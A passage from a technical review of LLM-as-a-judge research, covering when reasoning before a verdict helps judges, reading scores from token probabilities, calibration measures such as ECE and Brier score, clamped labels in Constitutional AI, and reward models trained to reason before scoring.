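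Jayarao and colleagues also gave the non-thinking judges more compute in other ways, which helps separate the effect of reasoning from that of computation. Combining three immediate verdicts tripled the compute and raised the 4B model's average accuracy by 0.9 points. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt took seven to nine times as much compute and added 4.5 points. Thinking added 10.5 points with less compute than either, so the amount of computation can't explain the gain by itself. Unlike a judge that gives three separate immediate verdicts, a thinking judge can use one result to work out the next.

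The compute figures understate how much thinking slows a model down. They count arithmetic operations, including those needed to read the prompt, which is why including seven examples takes so much compute. A model reads its prompt in parallel but generates its output one token at a time, so thinking adds proportionally more to the waiting time than to the operation count. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens instead, and found that with thinking on, Qwen3 4B used 3.4 times as many on a set of safety prompts and 11.2 times as many on a set of synthetic instructions.

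### Verdicts that need checking

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The gains from thinking, relative to the extra compute, were largest in mathematics and coding. The gains were small in safety and knowledge, and thinking sometimes made the judge worse.

They then read individual cases to find out why. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check a response's intermediate steps or internal consistency. It made little difference when the better response was obvious on the surface or the question tested factual recall. This makes sense because a judge can redo a calculation but can't work out a date it never learned. Reasoning made judgments worse when the judge brought in considerations irrelevant to the question.

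A similar gain appears when a judge has to keep track of a changing situation. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, had judges follow an agent through household tasks, text games, online shopping and other simulated environments. After each action, the judge estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how close the agent was to its goal. They measured the error as

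D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the estimated and true progress, so 0 is perfect. With reasoning, Qwen3-14B's average error fell from 0.424 to 0.349, which corresponds to a rise in correlation from roughly 0.64 to 0.76. The error fell most, from 0.542 to 0.371, in simulated science experiments, where the judge has to follow long chains of cause and effect.

Ratings of style and conversation are less predictable. In *SEEval*, Wu, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared two prompts for rating the Topical-Chat replies that Chiang and Lee had used. The first, from the popular grading method G-Eval, lists evaluation steps and then asks for a score. The second asks for a written analysis before the score. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human ratings, using one output per reply at the most deterministic setting.

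| Judge | Score at once | Analysis, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.575 | 0.639 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.683 | 0.659 |
| Command R+ | 0.597 | 0.555 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.665 | 0.691 |

Written analysis helped two judges, including the older Claude model, and hurt two, including the newer one. When judges rate a reply's naturalness or engagingness, there is often no hidden error to find. Analysis may also narrow the spread of the scores, which lowers their correlation with finely graded human ratings.

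### When an explanation is not a check

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of prompted reasoning, found that it slightly reduced judges' agreement with humans. The study combined 25 open models, none of them reasoning models, with 15 ways of prompting a judge, and compared the verdicts with human choices on four datasets. The simplest prompt, which asked directly for the better response, averaged 66.2% agreement. Asking for an explanation first, known as *chain-of-thought* prompting, lowered the average to 65.6%, a statistically significant difference. Sampling nine such explanations and taking a majority vote only brought it back to 66.2%.

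Some elaborate prompts did much worse. Debates between several roles played by the same model averaged about 62%. A prompt that made the judge compare the responses aspect by aspect in a single pass averaged 60.8%. On LLMBar-Adversarial, a dataset in which the worse response has been made superficially attractive, this prompt got 40.8%, compared with 53.5% for the direct verdict. A list of aspects probably leads the judge to credit fluency or detail even when a response hasn't done what the user asked. Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing in the cases where reasoning made judgments worse.

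But the best prompts in the study also had the judge write before its verdict. They just gave it a more specific job than explaining:

| What the judge does before its verdict | Average accuracy | LLMBar-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| Explains its reasoning | 65.6% | 53.6% |
| Writes criteria for this task | 67.1% | 56.2% |
| Writes its own answer | 67.1% | 57.5% |
| Writes criteria and its own answer | 67.6% | 58.3% |
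| Analyzes each response separately, then compares | 67.9% | 61.8% |

Liu, Shi and colleagues therefore found evidence against asking judges for a general explanation, but this does not show that reasoning first is unhelpful in general. A judge told only to explain may describe the two responses and then choose the one it would have chosen anyway, whereas a judge that has written its own answer can check the responses against it. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. Llama 2 7B scored about 50% with the simplest prompt, and using the best prompt for each dataset raised its accuracy by 9.2 points on average. The gain was only 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 405B, the most accurate of the 25 models.

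### Weak and strong judges

Whether a judge needs its rationale also depends on the judge. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE, which measures consistency and needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question, once in each order. Let y<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if it prefers answer i when i comes first, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. The inconsistency for a question is

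(1/15) · (number of pairs with y<sub>ij</sub> ≠ −y<sub>ji</sub>),

which is the share of pairs where the verdict changes when the answers swap places.

The easy version uses answers from six models of very different strength. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the differences are subtle. The standard prompt asks for an explanation and then a verdict. In a follow-up, Feng and colleagues told the same 13 judges to give only the verdict. Six of the 13 show how varied the results were (lower is better):

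| Judge | Easy, with rationale | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with rationale | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.191 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

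On the easy pairs, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without a rationale. On the hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent, though three of those six improved only slightly. Feng and colleagues were only partly right to conclude that weak judges need the rationale and some strong ones don't. GPT-4o mini was the second least consistent judge on the hard pairs, yet it improved by 17% without a rationale. DeepSeek-V3 ranked eleventh of 13 with a rationale but improved by 25% without one, which made it one of the strongest judges.

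The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge in the test, is also weak evidence of how well models judge without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, another of the 13 judges, are reasoning models, so the verdict-only prompt removed only their visible rationale.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always chose the longer answer would have a perfect consistency score. Across the 13 judges, the more inconsistent ones made more errors on RewardBench 2 (rank correlation 0.89), but a new prompt that makes a judge more consistent may not make it more accurate.

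The other studies suggest that reasoning helps most when an item is just beyond what the judge can do without it. Qwen3 0.6B gained a lot on easy chat and almost nothing on Chat Hard, while the 4B model did the reverse. Liu, Shi and colleagues found that weaker models tended to gain more from their best prompt, with a rank correlation of −0.455 between a model's accuracy with the simplest prompt and its largest gain. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, larger models had less to gain from switching between modes because they were already more accurate without thinking.

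### When the prompt already supplies the steps

Safety was the exception in Jayarao and colleagues' results. The 4B judge scored 87.7% with thinking. Without thinking, it scored 95.3% when given a *rubric* (a written list of what to look for), 91.7% with seven examples, and 90.0% with a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rubrics defined a correct refusal, penalized responses that hedged or amplified harmful content, and covered needless refusals of harmless requests. Jayarao and colleagues argue that safety verdicts depend on following a specific policy. The prompt can specify where a developer draws the line between a cautious answer and a needless refusal, which a judge can't deduce on its own.

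The comparison favored the rubric, however, because Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate one for each subset of RewardBench, which gave the judge a hint about what the items were testing. They didn't report results for a judge with both thinking and a rubric, which might have done better. A rubric also needs a judge that can follow it. For the 0.6B model, the rubric lowered accuracy on safety from 47.8% to 44.0%.

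In mathematics and code, the rubric was a poor substitute for reasoning. It raised the 4B judge from 77.1% to only 78.5%, compared with 96.1% for thinking, because the judge still had to do all the checking that the rubric called for. The reference answer raised it to 85.7% because it contained some of that work.

Using the same criteria for every verdict can also help. Feng and colleagues had a judge write a rubric once for each question and use it for all 15 pairs, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. They think that judges otherwise change their standards depending on which two answers they see. *SEEval* applies a similar idea to ratings. The judge explains the rating task once, and this explanation becomes part of the prompt for every text. For all four judges, this gave a higher average correlation on Topical-Chat than analyzing each reply separately (0.690 versus 0.659 for Claude 3.5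 Sonnet).

### Current frontier models

Studies from 2026 find smaller effects, partly because their judging tasks are easier. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judges marked 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Their accuracy averaged 96.5%, and lowering their reasoning effort from medium to low changed it by only 0.1 percentage points on average.

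The marking was easy even though the questions were hard, because each judge also received the correct answer and mostly had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. The study also never switched reasoning off, so it only shows that a little reasoning was about as good as more. Shen and colleagues found the same with gpt-oss-20b, whose error was 0.324 at low effort and 0.322 at medium.

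The way Vaugrante and Hagendorff labeled the answers also made a difference harder to find. They treated the majority verdict as the truth when at least 90% of their 60 judge configurations agreed, which settled 553 of the 600 items. They resolved the other 47 by hand, and on those items the change in effort altered 13.5% of the verdicts but moved accuracy by only 0.3 points. The prompt had a larger effect on the kind of error. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. That share was 52.4% when the prompt included long instructions, examples and a step-by-step procedure, though overall accuracy barely changed.

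*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT judges with and without thinking as they screened users' prompts for attacks. Every judge did better without thinking on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The paper attributes this to the task description, which was already explicit, so more reasoning only added complexity. That explanation fits the results for safety rubrics. But the test limited thinking to 1,024 tokens, or low effort for GPT models, and used a single cutoff of 0.5 for calling a prompt an attack. If thinking shifted the scores up or down, another cutoff might have reduced the gap.

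*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) measured agreement between models, since moral questions have no answer key. Five frontier models judged 100 scenarios with and without thinking. Overall agreement was about the same in both modes. On 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with thinking. Some of that rise could be chance, since scenarios with unusually high disagreement in one run tend to show less in the next. "Lightweight thinking" averaged 33 reasoning tokens per call for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so reporting only that thinking was on leaves out how much each model reasoned.

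Mahmud's circuit reviews involved real checking without a reference answer. Thinking made no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 on these reviews, but the model was already close to perfect without it. These results don't rule out a large benefit for frontier judges on items they still get wrong.

### Reasoning on some items only

If the benefit depends on the item, a developer can save money by reasoning only where it is likely to help. Zhang and colleagues trained a small *router* for this. It reads a numerical summary of the prompt and the two responses, and decides whether the judge should think. Let r be 1 if the resulting verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be its cost relative to an immediate verdict. The router learns to

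maximize E[r], subject to E[c] ≤ C,

where E is the average over items and C is the budget. Because new items may differ from the training data, the full method prepares for an unfavorable mix. It gives more weight to items that the judge gets wrong when it estimates accuracy, and to expensive items when it estimates cost.

On data like its training data, the router matched the accuracy of a judge that always reasoned while using about half the compute, and it often did better. It could do better only if some immediate verdicts were right where the reasoned ones were wrong and the router could identify such items in advance. On the three benchmarks, which it had not seen in training, it also beat a router that chose items at random. With an average of four times the compute of immediate verdicts, the 8B judge reached 90.0%.

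## Reading a score from token probabilities, and calibration

Nearly all the experiments described so far took the verdict from the judge's text. But a judge that writes "4" has computed a probability for every score it could have written. These probabilities make up its *score distribution*, and a developer who can see them gets a finer score and some idea of how unsure the judge was. Writing a rationale before the score changes this distribution, so comparisons of written verdicts can miss part of the effect of reasoning first.

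### The top score and the mean

There are two common ways to turn a score distribution into a single number. One takes the most likely score, which is also what the judge writes at the most deterministic setting. The other takes the mean,

mean = Σ<sub>k</sub> k · p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of score k. In this made-up example, a judge scores two responses from 1 to 5.

| Response | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Top score | Mean |
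|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.83 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.10 |

A and B have the same top score, but A has a higher mean, partly because the judge gave B a 30% chance of a 1 or a 2 and A only a 10% chance.

A yes-or-no verdict works the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that count as "yes" and all those that count as "no", then divides:

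P(yes) = q(yes) / (q(yes) + q(no)).

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.62 to "yes" tokens and 0.20 to "no" tokens, P(yes) is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.20), or about 0.76. A written verdict would keep only the "yes". The calculation also leaves out the remaining 0.18, which the judge assigned to tokens that aren't verdicts.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mean with the top answer on RewardBench and MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained to judge. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

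In pointwise scoring, most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. When Llama scored responses from 1 to 9 without a rationale, its most probable scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean identified the better response in 69% of those pairs. A tie counts as half right, so breaking the ties should add about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 percentage points. The mean's actual advantage was 7.1 points.

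A finer scale doesn't prevent ties if the judge keeps using the same few numbers. When Wang, Zhang and Choi switched to a 1–99 scale, GPT-4o's top scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs instead of 17%. GPT-4o strongly favors round numbers. In one test it gave a typical multiple of five a probability of 0.036, but a neighboring number only 0.002.

### One rationale shows only part of the spread

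The score distribution of a reasoning-first judge depends on the rationale it happened to write. Across all the rationales it might have written for the same input, the probability of score s is

p(s | x) = Σ<sub>r</sub> p(r | x) · p(s | x, r).

For a fixed input x, the variance of the score then splits into two parts:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | r)] + Var(E[s | r]).

The term E[Var(s | r)] is the average spread in the score that remains after the judge has written a rationale. The term Var(E[s | r]) is the spread of the mean score across rationales. A developer who generates one rationale and then reads the score-token probabilities sees only the spread that remains after that rationale.

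Suppose a response contains a subtle fault, and the judge's rationale identifies it 60% of the time. When it does, the judge gives a score of 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. When it doesn't, the judge gives a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1.

| | Mean score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| After a rationale that finds the fault (60%) | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| After a rationale that misses it (40%) | 4.1 | 0.09 |
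| Across all rationales | 2.9 | 1.05 |

The variance between rationales is 0.6 × 0.4 × (4.1 − 2.1)² = 0.96, and adding the variance within each rationale gives a total of 0.09 + 0.96 = 1.05. After any one rationale, the judge looks almost certain, with a standard deviation of 0.3, although a second attempt could easily move its score by two points. The probabilities at the score token don't capture the variance between rationales, which is more than 90% of the total.

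Sampling several rationales recovers it. With n rationales, the average of their mean scores has a variance of 0.96/n, so its standard deviation falls from 0.98 with one rationale to 0.49 with four and 0.31 with ten. The differences between the samples also show how unsure the judge is. Reading the probabilities after each rationale helps much less, because averaging the written scores instead would give an only slightly higher variance of 1.05/n.

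A judge that has found an arithmetic error should be more certain of its score than it was before, so a narrow distribution isn't a fault in itself. It is a problem when a different rationale would have made the judge equally certain of a different score.

Real models aren't perfectly consistent, so the p(s | x) in the formula may also differ from the distribution the same model would give with no rationale. Experiments therefore have to compare the two.

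### Accuracy with and without a rationale

Wang, Zhang and Choi made that comparison using a reasoning-first prompt, which asked for a short explanation before the verdict, and a prompt that asked for the verdict alone. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses, its standard deviation averaged 0.039 of the scale's range with the explanation and 0.103 without it, or about 0.3 and 0.8 points on the 1-to-9 scale.

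Removing the explanation often made the scores more accurate, especially when the experimenters used the mean. The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench for judges that scored one response at a time.

| Judge | Top score, with → without explanation | Mean, with → without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 84.0 | 87.4 → 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 → 72.2 | 72.7 → 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 → 62.7 | 63.8 → 72.1 |
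| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 → 66.0 | 64.6 → 75.2 |

On average, removing the explanation raised accuracy by 1.4 points for the top score and 6.5 points for the mean. Most of this gain would not appear in a study of written scores alone. The mean was more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases, counting MT-Bench and each RewardBench category separately and including judges that scored two responses in one prompt.

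The result applies mostly to small judges. When GPT-4o scored one response at a time, removing the explanation helped on two of the five sets of items and hurt on three. The result also seems to conflict with the large gains from thinking that Jayarao and colleagues found on the same benchmark. Without an explanation, Llama's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 81.9% on mathematics and code, where Qwen3 4B had gained most from thinking. But Llama wrote a short explanation about a single response, while Qwen3, a reasoning model, compared two responses side by side. A short explanation may commit the judge to a conclusion without much of the checking needed to justify it.

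In pairwise ranking, where the judge picks the better response instead of scoring each one, the small models were less accurate when they didn't explain first. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, and Mistral's fell from 63.9% to 59.1%. Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, far below guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench and fell from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two responses takes a more capable judge, so for a small model the benefit of reasoning can outweigh the loss of information about the model's uncertainty.

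They advise developers to omit the explanation and use the mean, with pairwise ranking for large judges and pointwise scoring for small ones. This advice now calls for caution because the judges date from 2024 and none was a reasoning model. The experiment also allowed each reasoning-first judge only one rationale, generated at the most deterministic setting, so it compared one sample of the judge's reasoning with a full distribution of immediate scores. Averaging over ten rationales might have eliminated the difference, though it would have taken far more compute than reading one token.

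### Forcing a verdict at the first token

Reading a verdict from the first token's probabilities assumes that the judge model was about to give one. On a hard pair, it might have started with "To compare these" instead, even if the prompt required a single letter. Software can still compare the probabilities of the two letters at that position and return the more likely letter. *Constrained decoding*, which blocks every token that would break the required format, also produces a verdict in such cases.

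In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested what such forced readings measure. They had five small open models judge pairs of responses in both orders, with hidden reasoning off and a prompt that ended "Answer with exactly one character". On JudgeBench, the three Qwen3 judges did not start their answer with a verdict in at least one order on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model and the labels. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the figure was under 3%.

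Qwen3-8B began with a verdict in both orders on 51% of JudgeBench pairs when the labels were X and Y, but on 68% when they were 1 and 2. It did so on every item in LLMBar, a set of short tests of instruction following.

Villuri and colleagues then compared the forced reading with the verdict the judge reached after writing freely, using the 924 pairs on which a judge had not committed in both orders. When the responses swapped places, the forced verdict changed on 89.7% of the pairs and the written verdict on 47.5%. In 827 of the 829 cases where the forced verdict changed, it had favored whichever response came first. An experimenter who used forced readings would therefore greatly overestimate these judges' position bias.

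The two methods' accuracy differed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions and by 6.7 points at most. This makes sense if the judge can't tell which response is better. Always picking the first response is right in one of the two orders, which gives 50% accuracy, the same as random guessing gives on average. An accuracy test therefore can't show that the forced reading has replaced a guess with a fixed preference for the first position.

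On up to 5.5% of the pairs where the judges gave their verdict first, they wrote the letter for one response, then reasoned and concluded in favor of the other. Some of Mahmud's circuit reviewers also reversed their verdicts this way.

Forced readings may also have affected the pairwise ranking results above. When the small models judged without giving an explanation, Wang, Zhang and Choi wrote the opening of the judge's reply and read the next token. This could explain some of the poor results, but probably not Llama's, because Llama nearly always began its reply with a verdict in the later study.

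A developer can check for the problem without labels by counting how often the judge's most likely first token is a valid verdict. Villuri and colleagues suggest letting the judge generate text only when that token is not a valid verdict, which avoided 85.5% of the generation in their tests.

### Measuring calibration

A judge can rank responses well and still be wrong about how reliable its verdicts are. *Calibration* is the match between its confidence and its accuracy: of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The experimenter sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten, and computes

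ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub> / n) · |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|,

where n<sub>m</sub> is the number of verdicts in bin m, n is the total, and the last two terms are the averages within the bin.

A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. Each of these three imaginary judges is right on 80% of items:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on every verdict | 0.19 | 0.196 |
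| 80% on every verdict | 0 | 0.160 |
| 98% on the easy half, 62% on the hard half, and right that often on each | 0 | 0.128 |

The judge that always reports 80% has a perfect ECE, but its scores don't help find the bad verdicts. The Brier score, a squared error, gives a better score to a judge that can tell easy items from hard ones. Because ECE doesn't measure this ability, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report it in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* but don't use it to choose between methods.

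To compute a squared error for a pair of scored responses, Wang, Zhang and Choi first turn the two score distributions into one number between −1 and 1. If X and Y are the scores of the two responses and σ is a standard deviation, the number is

E[X − Y] / (E|X − Y| + σ(X − Y)).

For responses A and B in the first table, this gives 0.27. That becomes 0.63 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a mild preference for A. Using only the top scores would have given 0.5, because they are tied.

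By this measure, the explanation made Llama worse on RewardBench, with an error of 0.198 against 0.155 without it. It made GPT-4o negligibly better, with an error of 0.099 against 0.102. GPT-4o's pairwise rankings on MT-Bench show that accuracy can improve while calibration worsens. The explanation raised accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3%, but it also raised the squared error from 0.101 to 0.136. The accuracy figure covers only pairs on which the human judges were unanimous, while the squared error also covers pairs on which they disagreed, where a confident verdict adds more error.

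When people disagree about which response is better, there may be no right answer for a judge's confidence to match. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a judge to match the distribution of human verdicts. Judges without this training do this poorly. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, the correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's scores and the amount of human disagreement on MT-Bench was only 0.21 with an explanation and 0.24 without.

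### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

Anthropic encountered overconfident labels years before reasoning models existed. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model judge chose the less harmful of two responses, and its choices became training labels for a preference model, which then supplied the rewards. When the judge chose without reasoning first, Anthropic used its probabilities for the two options as labels, which worked much better than rounding them to 0 and 1.

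When the judge reasoned first, it usually named the better response in its reasoning, so the probability of the final letter was close to 0 or 1. A policy trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The developers therefore *clamped* the labels, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results.

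The Bradley-Terry formula shows how strong this correction was. A label of p pushes the difference between the two rewards towards ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 4.6 for a label of 0.99, 1.4 for 0.8 and only 0.4 for 0.6. Clamping limits how much any one verdict can affect the rewards, but it doesn't calibrate the labels. Labels of 0.65 and 0.99 both become 0.6, and if the judge is right nine times out of ten, 0.6 is far too low.

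The developers could have estimated the probabilities better by sampling several rationales for each label, as the variance formula suggests. They had 182,831 comparisons to label, so sampling ten rationales for each would have required about 1.8 million rationales. The policy trained on the clamped labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than one trained on labels from immediate choices.

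### How sure are judges that reason?

More recent judges show the same overconfidence at the verdict token. In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini checked claims against source documents, wrote an analysis and then gave a verdict in JSON. On three public datasets, the verdict had a probability above 0.999 on at least 99.4% of items.

The researchers tested whether the small remaining differences in confidence could identify errors. They used *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51 on the three datasets. Three Qwen3.5 models scored between 0.32 and 0.49, so the Qwen3.5 models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The verdict probabilities did much better on some checks from the job site Indeed, where the researchers work. AUROC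 was 0.91 for detecting whether a text attributed anything to a source, but the judge was right on 98.7% of those 476 items, so that figure depends on about six errors.

Developers often can't see token probabilities. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's interface did not provide them for any Claude model, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them when reasoning was on. Even if the probabilities were visible, asking a reasoning model for only the score would not recover the distribution it had before its hidden reasoning.

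*VERDI* instead looks for doubt in the rationale, using signals such as the share of intermediate conclusions that agree with the verdict and the share of quoted text that appears in the source. A small statistical model fitted to labeled examples combines these signals into a confidence score. This raised the AUROC on the three public datasets to 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge on three of Indeed's factual checks, sending the least certain 18% to 23% of verdicts to a person would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors. The method did worse than chance on a check for overpromising, where it had fewer explicit claims to count.

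Another is to run the judge several times. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found that the verdict is nearly certain after a single stretch of thinking. They therefore ignore the token probabilities and count votes across many runs. A simple majority treats 5 votes to 4 the same as 9 to 0, so they measure the margin as

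s = ½ ln((a + 1) / (b + 1)),

where a and b are the votes for each response. This is 0.09 for 5 to 4 and 1.15 for 9 to 0. A second quantity captures how often the judge declared a tie, which can depend heavily on the prompt. Three slightly different wordings gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tie rates of 12%, 21% and 38% on the same items. A model with three parameters, fitted to a small labeled set, turns the votes into probabilities. This predicted human preferences more accurately than a majority vote.

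The fitting matters because a judge's spread, even when recovered in full, may not match its accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of confidence for judges that reason before they choose: the judge's stated confidence, a vote among ten sampled verdicts, and a *probe* that predicts from the judge's internal state whether the verdict is right. The probe is a simple linear model, and it is a small example of a numerical output placed after reasoning. The researchers trained it on separate examples from the two PPE datasets. The table gives ECE, where lower is better, for two of the judges.

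| Judge and dataset | Stated confidence | Vote of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, PPE Preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE Preference | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
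| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

For Llama, ten votes were usually worse than simply asking. On JudgeBench its votes agreed too often, which made it overconfident, while Qwen's agreed too rarely. If every rationale contains the same mistake, the variance between rationales is small and the judge is still wrong. Adding other models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) found that the majority verdict of 17 judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons was wrong 34% of the time. On the half of the items that the paper's method rated safest, it was wrong 20% of the time.

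Stated confidence looks better on RewardBench than it is, because the judges are right on most of the items and a judge that is always confident is therefore usually correct. The probe was underconfident on RewardBench because it had been trained on harder data. A developer who calibrates a judge on difficult items and then uses it on easy ones should expect it to be underconfident too.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) also reports that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives an example in which a panel of three judges read evidence both for and against the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The panel could have answered "conflicting", as the benchmark's annotators had, but it answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. When Xu later asked judges directly whether the evidence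 on such claims was mixed, two of them recognized the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had chosen a side.

Training may cause some of this. Developers usually train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which studied question answering rather than judging, found that this kind of training harms calibration. Its method has the model state a confidence q after reasoning and subtracts (q − c)² from the reward, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50% confidence. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

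### Calibrating a judge that doesn't write

A judge that scores in a single pass still has its full distribution, but the probabilities may be too extreme. A standard correction is *Platt scaling*, which replaces the probability p with

sigmoid(a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b),

where a and b come from a set of labeled examples. With a = 0.4 and b = −0.3, for instance, 0.98 becomes 0.78. If a is positive, the correction never changes which of two verdicts has the higher confidence, so it can fix overconfidence but can't help a judge whose confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

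Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether such a correction still works during training, as the policy's responses change. Their company, FuturixAI, built a judge by adding a trained output layer to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one pass, without writing a rationale or seeing the reference answer, the judge gives the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They compared it with the original model, which they scored from the probabilities of its answer letters, and used the same prompt and calibration procedure for both. On 25,600 solutions that the policy wrote during training, the trained layer had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the answer letters. A policy trained with the new judge improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a mathematics test, while one trained with the answer key reached 76.9%.

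The judge was not always well calibrated. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that it mostly failed at first, the judge gave the policy's solutions an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

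## Reward models trained to reason before they score

Most of the reasoning judges in the experiments above had learned to reason by solving problems rather than by judging. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models directly on judging. The model writes a rationale and a verdict, a program compares the verdict with a label, and reinforcement learning makes the rationales that led to correct verdicts more likely.

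The approach builds on the *generative verifier*, which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues introduced in 2024 for checking solutions to mathematics problems. Scalar reward models had done this job before. The generative verifier instead answered "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a solution was correct, and the reward was the probability of "Yes". One version first wrote a step-by-step check. Its reward was the average over K sampled checks,

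reward = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> P(Yes | x, r<sub>k</sub>),

where x is the problem with its solution and r<sub>k</sub> is the k-th check. The average captures the variation between rationales that a single rationale hides. But the verifier learned to write its checks by imitating examples. Imitation doesn't teach a model which of its own rationales tend to end in the right verdict, and the later methods do.

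### The usual recipe

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, used all the steps that have since become common:

1. Collect pairs of responses with a label for the better one. They had about 72,000 pairs from chat, safety, mathematics and code.
2. Fine-tune the judge on a stronger model's rationales. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote rationales for about 8,700 pairs. Roughly a quarter ended in the wrong verdict, so OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after seeing the right one.
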